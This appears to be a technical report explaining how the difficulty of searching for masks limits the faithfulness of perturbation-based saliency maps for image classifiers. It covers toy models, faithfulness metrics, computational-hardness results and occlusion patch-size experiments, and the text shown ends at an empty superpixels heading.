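# How the search for masks limits the faithfulness of perturbation-based saliency maps

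## What perturbation-based saliency maps claim about a model

A saliency map scores each part of an input by its importance to one prediction of a machine-learning model. For a photograph, the map is usually shown as a heatmap that is brighter where the scores are higher. Perturbation-based methods compute the scores by hiding parts of the input, running the model on what is left, and recording how the output changes. Other methods compute them from the model's internals, such as its gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each pixel changes. In medical imaging, for example, people who build or audit image classifiers use saliency maps to see whether a diagnosis is based on the lesion or on something else in the scan.

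In an early example, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus tested whether an image classifier located the object in a photo or relied on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball and ran the network at every position. For most positions the top label stayed "pomeranian". When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of that class fell sharply, and the top label became "tennis ball" as long as the ball stayed in view.

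The experiment shows only that turning these particular pixels grey, while leaving the rest unchanged, lowers the network's confidence in "pomeranian". A heatmap based on one grey square cannot establish a broader claim, such as that the network recognises a Pomeranian only by its face. Filling the same area differently might not have lowered the confidence, and covering two small squares elsewhere might have lowered it just as much.

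### Regions, masks and replacements

A region is the unit that a method keeps or hides as a whole. It can be a pixel, a square patch, a superpixel (a cluster of neighbouring pixels of similar colour) or, in a text, a word. A mask $m$ gives each region a 1 if the region stays and a 0 if it goes; some methods also allow values in between. The replacement $r$ is whatever fills the hidden regions: grey, blur, noise, inpainted content that a generative model invents to fit the surroundings, or a special mask token in a text. Together they turn the original input $x$ into the masked input

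$$x_m = m \cdot x + (1-m) \cdot r,$$

where the multiplication runs region by region. A mask of all ones returns the original image and a mask of all zeros returns pure replacement. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, use this formula for constant colour and for noise. For blur they let the mask set the strength of the blur at each pixel, which is a slightly different operation with the same purpose.

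Below, $f(x)$ is the model's score for the class in question, $N$ is the set of all regions, and $x_S$ is the masked input that keeps the regions in $S$ and replaces the rest.

### Keeping enough and removing enough

In what Fong and Vedaldi call the preservation game, the goal is to find the smallest part of the image that preserves the prediction when everything else is removed. In their deletion game, it is to find the smallest part whose removal destroys the prediction. If $t$ is the threshold for a confident prediction, the preservation game's solution is the smallest $S$ with $f(x_S) \ge t$, and the deletion game's is the smallest $S$ with $f(x_{N \setminus S}) < t$.

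A set of regions that passes the preservation test is a sufficient set. It is minimum-size if no other sufficient set has fewer regions, and irreducible if it has no smaller sufficient set inside it. An irreducible set may therefore be much larger than a sufficient set elsewhere in the image.

The two games can have very different answers. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, show a photo of seals in which a very small part of one whiskered face was enough to keep the classifier more than 90 percent confident. They had to remove a far larger region to destroy the prediction. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports images in which a small patch was enough for the network to predict the class, but removing that patch did not lower the network's confidence.

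When evidence is redundant, preserving a prediction can take fewer regions than destroying it. Suppose a model outputs 1 if region A or region B of an image is visible, and 0 otherwise. Keeping either region preserves an output of 1, but destroying it requires removing both. If the model instead needs A and B together, preserving the output requires keeping both, while removing either one destroys it. How many regions must be kept and how many must be removed therefore carry information about how the model combines its evidence, and a map that reports only one of these loses that information.

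Some methods merge the questions. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) describes a hybrid objective that maximises $f(x_m) - f(x_{1-m})$, the score inside the mask minus the score outside it. In the toy image, the smallest mask that maximises this difference keeps A and B under both models. This mask shows reasonably well where the evidence lies, but not whether the model needs both regions or only one.

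### One mask or a score for every region

Methods also differ in what they hand back. Some return a single best mask. Fong and colleagues set out what such a mask means when it really is the smallest one that keeps the output above a chosen level. It amounts to two claims. The mask itself works, and every smaller mask fails:

$$|m'| < |m^*| \;\Rightarrow\; f(x_{m'}) < t.$$

Here $|m|$ is the area that a mask keeps, and $m'$ ranges over the smooth masks that the method allows. Anyone can check that the mask works by running the model once. The mask is informative because of the further claim that every smaller mask fails, but that claim covers a huge family of inputs and depends on the search. If the method missed a smaller working mask, the claim is false, even though the picture looks just as convincing.

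Regions hidden by the best mask can still be relevant, though readers easily assume otherwise. In the toy image, "keep A" is a correct minimum-size answer even though it leaves out B. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) found that, in the convolutional networks of its time, about two non-overlapping sets of patches per image were each sufficient for a confident classification, or about five if the sets could share one patch. Keeping more of the image can also lower the score. In a porcupine photo from Fong and colleagues, the best 15 percent of the image scored higher than the whole image.

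Other methods return a score for every region, and at least three definitions of that score are in common use. One is the drop in output when only that region is removed. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) instead defines a pixel's importance as the expected output over random masks that keep it. A third definition is additive, meaning that the scores of all regions sum to the total difference $f(x) - f(r)$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys scores of this kind. The best known is the Shapley value, which averages the change in output from adding a region over all orders in which the regions could be added to the image.

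For the toy model that needs only A or B, with every mask equally likely, the three definitions give these numbers:

| Region | Drop when hidden alone | Mean output over masks that keep it | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| C (irrelevant) | 0 | 3/4 | 0 |

One column makes A look as useless as C, while another gives C three quarters of the top score. Every number is exact and no search has failed, so the disagreement comes from the definitions. Readers cannot interpret a heatmap's colours without knowing which definition produced it.

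### Faithfulness and how to measure it

Faithfulness, or fidelity, is the degree to which a map's claims about what the model responds to are true. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that it must be a matter of degree because every explanation simplifies, so a counterexample can always be found and a yes/no standard would fail every method. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, require a map to mark all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. This requirement depends on what "influence" means, since in the toy image neither A nor B influences the output while the other is in view.

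The usual tests rank the regions by their scores in the map and run the model again. Let $T_k$ be the $k$ highest-scoring of the $n$ regions.

- The deletion score is the area under $f(x_{N \setminus T_k})$ plotted against $k/n$, as regions disappear from the most important down. Lower is better.
- The insertion score is the area under $f(x_{T_k})$ plotted against $k/n$, as regions appear in the same order. Higher is better.

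Petsiuk and colleagues introduced both under these names, and they are still used. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026), for example, computes them on 500 ImageNet photos. In the toy image, the ranking A, B, C gets a deletion score of 0.50 and the ranking A, C, B gets 0.83, so the deletion score is worse when the irrelevant region is ranked second. Both rankings get an insertion score of 0.83, because the output reaches its maximum once A appears.

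Research on text models uses a closely related pair, which DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define for a selected set of words $S$:

$$\text{sufficiency}(S) = f(x) - f(x_S)$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(S) = f(x) - f(x_{N \setminus S})$$

Sufficiency is the confidence lost by keeping only $S$, so lower is better, despite the name. Comprehensiveness is the confidence lost by removing $S$, so higher is better. To grade a full ranking, DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words. The insertion and deletion curves contain the same information as these measures if removed features are replaced in the same way, since at each step the insertion curve equals $f(x)$ minus sufficiency and the deletion curve equals $f(x)$ minus comprehensiveness.

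Both text measures can be negative. On yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, one scoring method in the ERASER tests had an average sufficiency of −0.154, which means the model was more confident with a few selected words than with the whole passage.

All four measures share a weakness that Jacovi and Goldberg trace to an assumption behind heatmaps in general, that the parts of an input contribute independently. When parts interact, as A and B do, a ranking cannot describe what the model does, and the same ranking can score well on one curve and badly on the other.

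### Why a map that marks the object can still be unfaithful

A heatmap that highlights the dog in a dog photo looks right. Jacovi and Goldberg call this plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people, and they insist on separating it from faithfulness, meaning how well the explanation matches the model's reasoning. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation.

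Dabkowski and Gal point out that if polar bears are the only class in a dataset photographed in snow, a classifier could reach perfect accuracy on that class by detecting snow and ignoring the bear. A faithful map of that classifier would mark the snow. A test that compares the map with a box drawn around the bear would fail this map and pass an unfaithful one that marked the bear. Petsiuk and colleagues make the same point with a model that recognises a car by the road.

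Fong and Vedaldi found an example of this. In a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", their mask covered a spoon and not the jar of sauce. When they blurred each by hand, blurring the spoon lowered the class score more. They guessed that the training photos of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars, which seemed true of the ones they looked at. They therefore expected only moderate results in the pointing game, which counts how often the highest point of a map lies on the object. Their method scored 37 percent, against 28 percent for always pointing at the centre of the image and 51 percent for the best competitor. This is a poor result for finding objects, but it is almost no evidence about how faithful the maps are.

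The newest image evidence supports the same conclusion. Poolpol and colleagues tested saliency maps for a breast MRI classifier, producing them with gradient-based and attention-based methods and scoring them by deletion and insertion. In the malignant case they display, all the class-specific methods highlight the lesion, yet deletion scores over the test set ranged from 0.336 for Grad-CAM to 0.417 for the closely related HiResCAM. These averages include benign and lesion-free scans, so they are only loosely comparable with the malignant case. The classifier was right only 57 percent of the time, but this does not invalidate the test, because faithfulness depends on how well a map reflects the model, even when the model is wrong about the disease.

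### Three choices behind every map

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) classifies 26 explanation methods by how each removes features, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarises the results. This scheme specifies what a map would contain if the model could be run on every mask. Nobody can do that for a real image, because each additional region doubles the number of masks. It therefore helps to describe the maps people actually compute by three slightly different choices.

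Anyone making a perturbation-based saliency map has to choose what counts as a region and whether the map should show which regions preserve the model's output when kept, which regions reduce it when deleted, or some average over masks.

A saliency map also depends on what replaces the masked input. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). A standard additive method gives each input half the credit against a reference of (0, 0), but gives all the credit to $x_2$ against (1, 0). Both answers are correct for their respective comparisons. A replacement can also add evidence of its own, as when a patch of plain green suggests grass, and masked images are usually unlike anything in the training data. In the MRI study, when Poolpol and colleagues painted patches black, HiResCAM's deletion score was 0.358 and a random ranking's was 0.355 (lower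 is better), so the map looked no better than chance. When they instead removed patches inside the network's attention computation, the scores were 0.417 and 0.512, and the same map clearly beat the random ranking.

The remaining choice is how to search, meaning which masks a method tries within its budget, the number of times it may run the model to explain one prediction. For text classifiers, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) treats finding the explanation with the best sufficiency as a search over yes/no masks. Search error is the gap in score between the best mask, $m^*$, and the mask the method returns, $\hat m$, under the same objective, regions and replacement. For an objective $J$ that the method tries to maximise, it is $J(m^*) - J(\hat m)$.

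This report covers the search and its effects on the other two choices. If searching over pixels takes too much computation, a method uses larger patches, and its map cannot show anything finer than a patch. The harder a method searches for masks that change the output, the more likely it is to find one that works mainly because of the replacement rather than the content it hides.

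## How many masks there are and why the best one is hard to find

A yes/no mask has one of two values for each region, so $n$ regions allow $2^n$ masks. A 7 by 7 grid of patches has 49 regions and $2^{49}$ masks, about 563 trillion. Many image classifiers take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. If each of those 50,176 pixels is its own region, there are $2^{50176}$ masks, a number with 15,105 digits.

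Searching only masks of one size reduces the number of candidates, but not enough. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to keep exactly $k$ of $n$ regions, which is about 4.4 billion for 8 of 64. The times below assume a computer that runs the model 1,000 times a second.

| Masks to try | Number | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Keep exactly 2 of 64 regions | 2,016 | 2 seconds |
| Keep exactly 3 of 64 regions | 41,664 | 42 seconds |
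| Keep exactly 8 of 64 regions | 4,426,165,368 | 51 days |
| Any mask on a 7 by 7 grid | $2^{49} \approx 5.6 \times 10^{14}$ | about 18,000 years |
| Any mask on 64 regions | $2^{64} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{19}$ | about 585 million years |
| Any mask on 224 by 224 pixels | $2^{50176} \approx 3 \times 10^{15104}$ | out of the question |

In practice, search methods run the classifier a few thousand times per photo. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, divided photos into 64 superpixels and compared several search methods. On two of their image classifiers, the methods used between about 1,500 and 4,100 runs per photo. A method that used all 4,100 runs on eight-region masks would try fewer than one in a million of them.

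### A model with five regions

The difficulty is easier to see in a model small enough to solve completely. Its input has five regions, A to E. The score is 1 if the mask keeps both A and B, or both C and D. Otherwise it is 0.3 if the mask keeps E, and 0 if it does not. For example, the input could be a photo of two dogs on a lawn, where A and B are the halves of one dog's face, C and D are the halves of the other's, and E is the grass. The model gives "dog" a high score when the mask keeps a whole face, and a low score when it keeps only the grass.

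Here are all 32 masks, named by the regions they keep:

| Regions kept | Score 1 | Score 0.3 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | (none) |
| 1 | | E | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | AB, CD | AE, BE, CE, DE | AC, AD, BC, BD |
| 3 | ABC, ABD, ABE, ACD, BCD, CDE | ACE, ADE, BCE, BDE | |
| 4 | ABCD, ABCE, ABDE, ACDE, BCDE | | |
| 5 | ABCDE | | |

With a threshold of 0.9 for a confident prediction, 14 masks keep a sufficient set. The smallest are AB and CD, which are also the only irreducible ones, because each of the other 12 contains one of them. A method that returns either AB or CD solves the preservation game.

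The deletion game has different solutions. Removing any single region leaves the score at 1, and bringing it below 0.9 requires removing one region from each face. The smallest solutions are therefore AC, AD, BC and BD, the same four pairs that score 0 when they are the only regions kept.

### Why regions cannot be judged one at a time

Testing each region alone ranks them with the fewest runs. For five regions this takes twelve runs: the full image, the empty one, five with a single region kept and five with a single region hidden. In the example, keeping only E gives a score of 0.3, keeping any other single region gives 0, and hiding any single region leaves the score unchanged. Neither of the best two-region masks includes E, although these tests rank it as the most important region and suggest that the others do nothing.

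The twelve results do not contain enough information to identify the best two-region mask. They would be exactly the same if the model needed either A with C or B with D, instead of either A with B or C with D. They would also be the same if it needed either A with D or B with C. No two of these three models share a best two-region mask, so any rule that uses only the twelve results gives a wrong answer for at least two of them.

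What the single tests miss is interaction, meaning that the effect of one region depends on which others are present. Gu and colleagues write the score of a set as a sum of terms for single regions, pairs, triples and so on. For the example, let $a$ be 1 if the mask keeps A and 0 if it hides A, and likewise for the other letters. Then

$$f(x_S) = 0.3e + ab + cd - abcd - 0.3abe - 0.3cde + 0.3abcde.$$

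E is the only region with a term of its own. The pair terms $ab$ and $cd$ contain all the evidence in the two faces, and a method can detect $ab$ only by running the model on a mask that keeps both A and B. The longer terms correct for overlap, because two whole faces do not give a score of 2.

Testing all pairs is feasible, since 64 regions form only 2,016 pairs, about half as many tests as the largest searches above use. But there are 41,664 triples and 635,376 sets of four, and a trained network's interactions may involve more than two regions. If each face in the example consisted of three regions and the model needed all three, pair tests would miss both faces completely, just as single-region tests do here.

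Interactions would do less harm if they followed a pattern such as diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodularity: a region never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. If, in addition, no region ever lowers the score, then adding the best region at each step produces a set that can be only a bounded amount larger than the smallest. The five-region model breaks this pattern because its returns grow before they shrink. Adding B to an empty mask gains 0, adding it to A gains 1, and adding it to ACD gains 0 again.

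*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) shows that this is a general problem for explanations of single predictions. The paper scores a set of kept features by the probability that the prediction stays the same when the other features are filled with random values. In one example, a model takes three yes/no features and outputs 1 if the third is 1 and at least one of the others is too. All three are 1 in the input. Adding the first feature to the set raises the probability by 1/8 if no other feature is kept and by 1/4 if only the third is kept, but doesn't change it if only the second is kept.

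Keeping more of the input can also lower the score. In another of their examples, the model outputs 1 if either of two features is 1, and the input is (0, 1). When both features are random, the output is 1 with probability 3/4. Keeping only the first feature, which is 0, lowers this to 1/2. The same thing happened with Fong and colleagues' porcupine photo, where 15 percent of the image scored higher than the whole. Unless keeping more never lowers the score, testing one mask doesn't determine the results for the masks that contain it. The five-region model meets this condition, so a single run on AB determines the result for all eight masks that keep A and B.

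Bassan and colleagues did find these patterns in explanations of a model's behaviour averaged over all inputs, provided the features are independent. A saliency map explains a single prediction, so the result does not apply to it.

### A precise version of the problem

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, state the search as a problem in lossy compression, where the aim is to describe a signal as briefly as possible at a given level of error. The description here is the set $S$ of regions to keep. Random values fill the rest, and the distortion is the average squared change in the output:

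$$D(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(x) - f(x_S)\big)^2\right].$$

The rate function is the size of the smallest set whose distortion stays within a limit $\epsilon$:

$$R(\epsilon) = \min\{|S| : D(S) \le \epsilon\}.$$

In the five-region example the replacement is fixed, so the distortion needs no averaging. A mask that scores 1 has distortion 0, one that scores 0.3 has distortion $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.7)^2 = 0.245$, and one that scores 0 has distortion 0.5. So $R(\epsilon)$ is 2 when $\epsilon$ is below 0.245, 1 when $\epsilon$ is at least 0.245 but below 0.5, and 0 when $\epsilon$ is 0.5 or more.

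The best set is E at a limit of 0.3, but AB or CD at a limit of 0.1. No ranking of the five regions can put E first and also have A and B, or C and D, as its top two. A heatmap ranks the regions, so even a perfect search could not produce a heatmap of this model that is right at both limits. Gu and colleagues make the same observation about rankings built up one region at a time, whose first $k$ regions need not be the best $k$.

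### What makes the search hard

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input, $n$. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. The class NP contains the yes/no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution within such a bound. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. A proposed setting is easy to check, but a formula with 300 variables has $2^{300}$ possible settings.

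A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it. If they are different, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time method.

With one fixed replacement, the question "is there a sufficient set of at most $k$ regions?" belongs to NP, because one run of the model can check any proposed set. In general, nobody knows a similarly short way to confirm a "no", which requires ruling out every set of at most $k$ regions. It is therefore much easier to expose a false claim that a map shows the smallest set than to confirm a true one.

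Random replacement adds another difficulty. Macdonald and colleagues analyse yes/no inputs and models that are logical circuits, which neural networks of moderate size can reproduce exactly. They ask whether some set of at most $k$ features preserves the output with probability at least $\delta$ when the other features are random. For a yes/no output, this is the same as asking for a distortion of at most $(1-\delta)/2$. They report that the problem is complete for the class $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$ whenever $1/2 \le \delta < 1$. PP contains problems such as deciding whether more than half of a vast number of cases have some property, even if the margin is a single case. $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$ contains the problems one could solve by guessing an answer and checking it with a machine that solves PP problems instantly. Researchers assume that it is much harder than NP.

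Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, explain that the NP part of the name comes from choosing among all the sets, and the PP part from checking whether a given set is good enough.

Sampling can check a given set if it is enough to distinguish sets that preserve the output with probability at least $\delta$ from those that fall short of $\delta - \gamma$. Using $2\ln(3)/\gamma^2$ random fill-ins, rounded up, gives the right answer at least two times out of three, and repeating the test can make errors as rare as needed. For a gap of $\gamma = 0.1$, this takes 220 runs, however many regions the image has. That is still a lot for one set, since 4,100 runs would be enough to test only 18. Sampling also doesn't solve the problem of choosing among sets. Wäldchen and colleagues contrast this with Shapley values, which are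 also hard to compute exactly but which sampling can approximate well in some cases because a Shapley value is an average. Finding the smallest set means finding a minimum, which a random sample of masks can easily miss.

### Why a nearly smallest set is hard to find too

An explanation with 12 regions where 10 would do is hardly misleading. But Macdonald and colleagues prove that polynomial-time methods cannot guarantee even a set close to the smallest, unless P = NP. A method has approximation factor $c$ if its set is never more than $c$ times as large as the smallest. A method that keeps all $d$ features has factor $d$ and is useless. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method achieves a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$, however small the positive number $\alpha$ is. With $d = 50{,}176$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, that factor is about 17,000. This number is only an illustration, because the theorem concerns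 growth as $d$ increases and does not give a bound for a particular image size.

The proof embeds a SAT formula in a model. For a formula with 10 variables and a target probability of $\delta = 0.9$, the model's input has two parts: 70 features that hold seven copies of each variable, and a block of 1,000,001 other features. The model treats a variable as true only if all seven of its copies are 1, and then evaluates the formula. It outputs 1 if the formula is true or if every feature in the block is 1. The input to explain is all ones, so the block guarantees an output of 1.

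Now look for a small set that preserves this output when the other features are random.

- If some setting makes the formula true, keep the seven copies of each variable that is true in that setting. Those variables stay true. Each of the others becomes true only if seven random bits all happen to be 1, a chance of 1 in 128. All ten variables therefore have their intended values with probability at least $1 - 10/128$, or about 0.92. A set of at most 70 features is enough.
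- If no setting makes the formula true, only the block can produce a 1. Leaving out a single one of its features lowers the probability to 1/2. The smallest set has 1,000,001 features.

Any method that comes within a factor of 10,000 of the smallest set can distinguish these cases and therefore determine whether the formula has a solution. This is easy for 10 variables, since there are only 1,024 settings to try, but the construction also works for formulas with thousands of variables. The block can be made large enough that a method with any factor of the form $d^{1-\alpha}$ could still distinguish the cases. A fast method with such a factor would therefore solve SAT fast, and P would equal NP. Wäldchen and colleagues show that the result still holds when the check on each set only has to be approximate.

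The method in this argument may read the model's complete description. Access to weights and gradients is therefore no way around the theorem.

### How the replacement changes the difficulty

Saliency methods usually fill hidden regions with one fixed value, such as grey, but the results so far concern random values and yes/no inputs. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) extends these results to three kinds of replacement and to neural networks with numerical inputs. The networks use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. Here $n$ is the number of features, and $\varepsilon$ can be any positive number.

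| What fills the hidden features | What checking one set involves | Finding the smallest set | Approximation factor that remains hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed replacement | One run of the model | NP-complete | $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ |
| Random values | Estimating a probability | $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$-hard | $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ |
| The worst values in an allowed range | Proving that no values change the prediction | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | $n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ |

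The class $\Sigma_2^P$ in the last row contains questions of the form "is there a set such that, for all ways of filling the rest, the prediction stays the same?" Both this class and $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$ are at least as hard as NP, and researchers believe they are much harder.

Filling masked pixels with grey instead of random noise makes each mask trivial to check, but finding the best mask is still hard. The stronger the claim about replacements, the harder it is to find the smallest set of pixels that supports it.

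One might settle for an irreducible set. If revealing more regions never destroys the prediction, such a set is easy to find by removing regions one at a time and putting back any whose removal destroys the prediction. Otherwise, this procedure can stop too early. Suppose a model gives the same confident answer when regions A and B are both visible and when both are hidden, but not when only one is visible. Starting from the full image, the procedure keeps both because removing either alone fails, although it could have removed both at once. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues prove that for neural networks, no polynomial-time method can find an irreducible set for a single prediction unless P = NP, even with one fixed replacement for the hidden regions.

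### Taking the interactions away

If interactions cause the trouble, the smallest set should be easier to find in a model without them. Neural additive models provide the test. In such a model a separate small network reads each feature, and the output is the sum

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i).$$

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) finds the smallest set of features that keeps the prediction unchanged even when the hidden features take their worst values in a range around the input. Suppose the output is 5 above the level at which the prediction flips, and hiding the five features can lower it by at most 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1. The features don't interact, so these losses add up. Hiding the three features with the smallest losses lowers the output by at most 4, which is safe, but also hiding the feature with a loss of 3 could lower it by 7 and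 flip the prediction. The smallest sufficient set is therefore the two features with the largest losses, which can be found by sorting instead of searching.

The proof requires that a sufficient set stay sufficient when we replace any feature in it with a higher-ranked one from outside the set. This fails in the five-region model. Tests of single regions rank E above B, but replacing B with E in the set AB lowers the score from 1 to 0.3.

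Additivity removes the choice among sets, but the method must still find out how far each feature can lower the output. To do this, it queries a verifier, a program that proves statements about all inputs in a range. In the worst case, the number of queries grows linearly with the size of the model's description, whereas the standard approach for general networks may need a number that grows exponentially with the number of features. Each query can still be hard. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that for neural additive models with continuous inputs, checking whether one given set is sufficient is coNP-hard, or at least as hard as proving that a formula has no solution. If every feature can take only a few values, listing them is enough, and the whole problem takes polynomial time.

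In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) reintroduce limited interactions. Their models are still sums, but each term can depend on several features. They prove that the problem becomes $\Sigma_2^P$-hard again even if each term depends on at most a fixed number of features, regardless of how many the model has. In the worst case, the search is then as hard as for an unrestricted network.

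Two restrictions bring the number of queries back down. The first allows only a sparse pattern of interactions, with limited overlap between the terms. The second uses a stricter test of sufficiency, in which the prediction must hold even when each term gets its own copy of a hidden feature and the copies are filled in separately. In an example from Refaeli and colleagues, two terms share a hidden feature that can be 0 or 1. The terms contribute −2 and 3 when it is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1. The sum is 1 either way, so the prediction holds. With separate copies, both terms can contribute −2, so the sum can fall to −4 and the set fails the stricter test. A set that passes the stricter test always passes the ordinary one, but it may be larger than necessary.

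These results support the view that interaction makes the choice among sets hard, but they are of little direct use for photographs. An image classifier responds to edges, eyes and faces, which exist only as combinations of pixels, and nobody has shown that the interactions between pixels are sparse in the required sense.

### From worst cases to trained networks

All of these hardness theorems are about the worst case. If P and NP differ, every fast method fails on some models to find the smallest set, or anything close to it. The models in the proofs are contrived, with a logic puzzle built into them and a million decoy features. Training on photographs may never produce models like these. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* notes that these limits do not directly apply to the running time of practical approximate methods. Because their own theorem shows that no fast method can be guaranteed to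 work on every model, Macdonald and colleagues develop one without a guarantee and test it on images.

A shortcut can also do badly on a problem that is easy in theory. Finding the smallest set of features is easy for the additive models above. For these models, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues compared the smallest sets with the irreducible sets found by removing features one at a time, using three tabular datasets. On breast cancer data, the smallest sets had 4.0 features on average and the irreducible ones more than 16. On credit data, removing features in an arbitrary order left 12.4 on average, but removing the least influential first left 3.82, close to the minimum of 3.76. Computational hardness doesn't explain why the same shortcut was off by a factor of four on one dataset or why it was almost perfect on another.

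Nobody can compute the best mask for an image split into 64 regions, but if another method finds a better mask than a search did, the search fell short. Gu and colleagues took a greedy search, which adds the best region at each step, and gave it a better group of regions to start from. On one set of ImageNet photos, the average insertion score (higher is better) rose from 0.841 to 0.848 for the classifier ResNet-101, and from 0.668 to 0.704 for a version of the image-and-text model CLIP. Both improved searches used fewer runs than the original. The original search therefore fell short of the best possible score by at least 0.007 and 0.036 on average. These losses are modest, far smaller than the factors in the theorems, but the true losses could be larger because Gu and colleagues do not certify that their own masks are the best.

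The difficulty of the search also depends on the size of the smallest set of regions that preserves the prediction. If two of 64 regions are enough, trying all 2,016 pairs is certain to find them, regardless of how the model works. The number of runs becomes unmanageable only when the evidence is spread over many regions. Checking sets of every size takes far more runs. With 4,100 runs, one can try all 4,096 masks on 12 regions, but not all the masks on 13. Exhaustive search is therefore practical for short texts, where each word is a region, but on a photograph it requires regions so large that each covers about a twelfth of the picture.

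## Grouping pixels into patches and superpixels

The simplest way to shrink the search is to hide pixels in groups. Hiding the pixels of a 224 by 224 photo one at a time takes 50,176 runs of the classifier and reveals little, because greying out one pixel rarely changes the output. Cutting the photo into a 7 by 7 grid of patches reduces this to 49 runs, but the method can no longer tell the pixels within a patch apart.

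### Sliding a patch across the photo

Zeiler and Fergus's experiment with the Pomeranian is an example of occlusion. This method moves a patch of $p$ by $p$ pixels across the image in steps of $s$ pixels (the stride). The score at position $i$ is the drop in output,

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x^{(i)}),$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is the image with the patch centred at $i$. On an image $d$ pixels wide, the patch has $\lfloor (d-p)/s \rfloor + 1$ positions along each side. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, used a stride of 3, which gives a 29-pixel patch 66 positions per side on a 224-pixel image, or 4,356 runs in total. A stride of 1 would take 38,416.

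Software then stretches the 66 by 66 scores to the size of the photo. Each score describes a square of 29 by 29 pixels, and neighbouring squares share 26 of their 29 columns. A bright pixel in the finished map means that hiding the square around it lowered the output, but the pixels responsible may be up to 14 rows or columns away.

The best patch size depends on the size of the evidence, which nobody knows in advance. Bansal and colleagues demonstrated this with two images of a tennis ball on an empty background, one ball 19 pixels wide and the other 84. They tried patches of 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels. On the large ball, the three smallest patches gave blank maps. Even the 29-pixel patch covers only about 15 percent of that ball, too little to change the classification. On the small ball, the highlighted square grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball. It grew because a larger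 patch can shift further and still cover the whole ball, by 34 pixels in each direction for the 53-pixel patch.

Blank maps also occur with real photos. For a picture of a white fence, even a 53-pixel patch hardly lowered the classifier's output. Someone auditing the classifier could take such a map to mean that the fence doesn't matter, when the patch was too small to hide enough of it.

Bansal and colleagues measured how much patch size matters, using 1,735 ImageNet photos and four classifiers: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, and a version of each trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to pixels. They compared the maps from 29-pixel patches with those from the other four sizes, using a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical images. The average similarity was between 0.62 and 0.82, depending on the classifier. The specially trained versions did not give consistently steadier maps,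 probably because their training protects against changes to single pixels rather than the loss of a whole patch.

Changing a 53-pixel patch by one pixel barely altered the maps, with average similarities between 0.92 and 0.99. But it shifted the localisation error, which measures how badly a map locates the main object, by about 10 percentage points. The error for a photo had a standard deviation of 0.09 for GoogLeNet (average error 0.35) and 0.12 for ResNet-50 (average error 0.46), compared with 0.04 and 0.07 for the specially trained versions. One likely reason for the shift is that localisation tests usually draw a box around the bright part of the map and count it as right or wrong, so a slight change can flip the result. Insertion and deletion scores varied by only 0.01 to 0.02 for the two ordinary classifiers, so the shift in localisation error is weak evidence of a change in faithfulness.

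Larger changes in patch size did affect the faithfulness scores. Across the five sizes, a photo's insertion score had a standard deviation of about 0.14 for GoogLeNet and 0.15 for ResNet-50. No size was best on both tests. For GoogLeNet, patches of about 53 pixels had an average insertion score of 0.51, compared with 0.41 across all five sizes (higher is better). Their deletion score was slightly worse, at 0.16 compared with 0.15 (lower is better).

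### Superpixels

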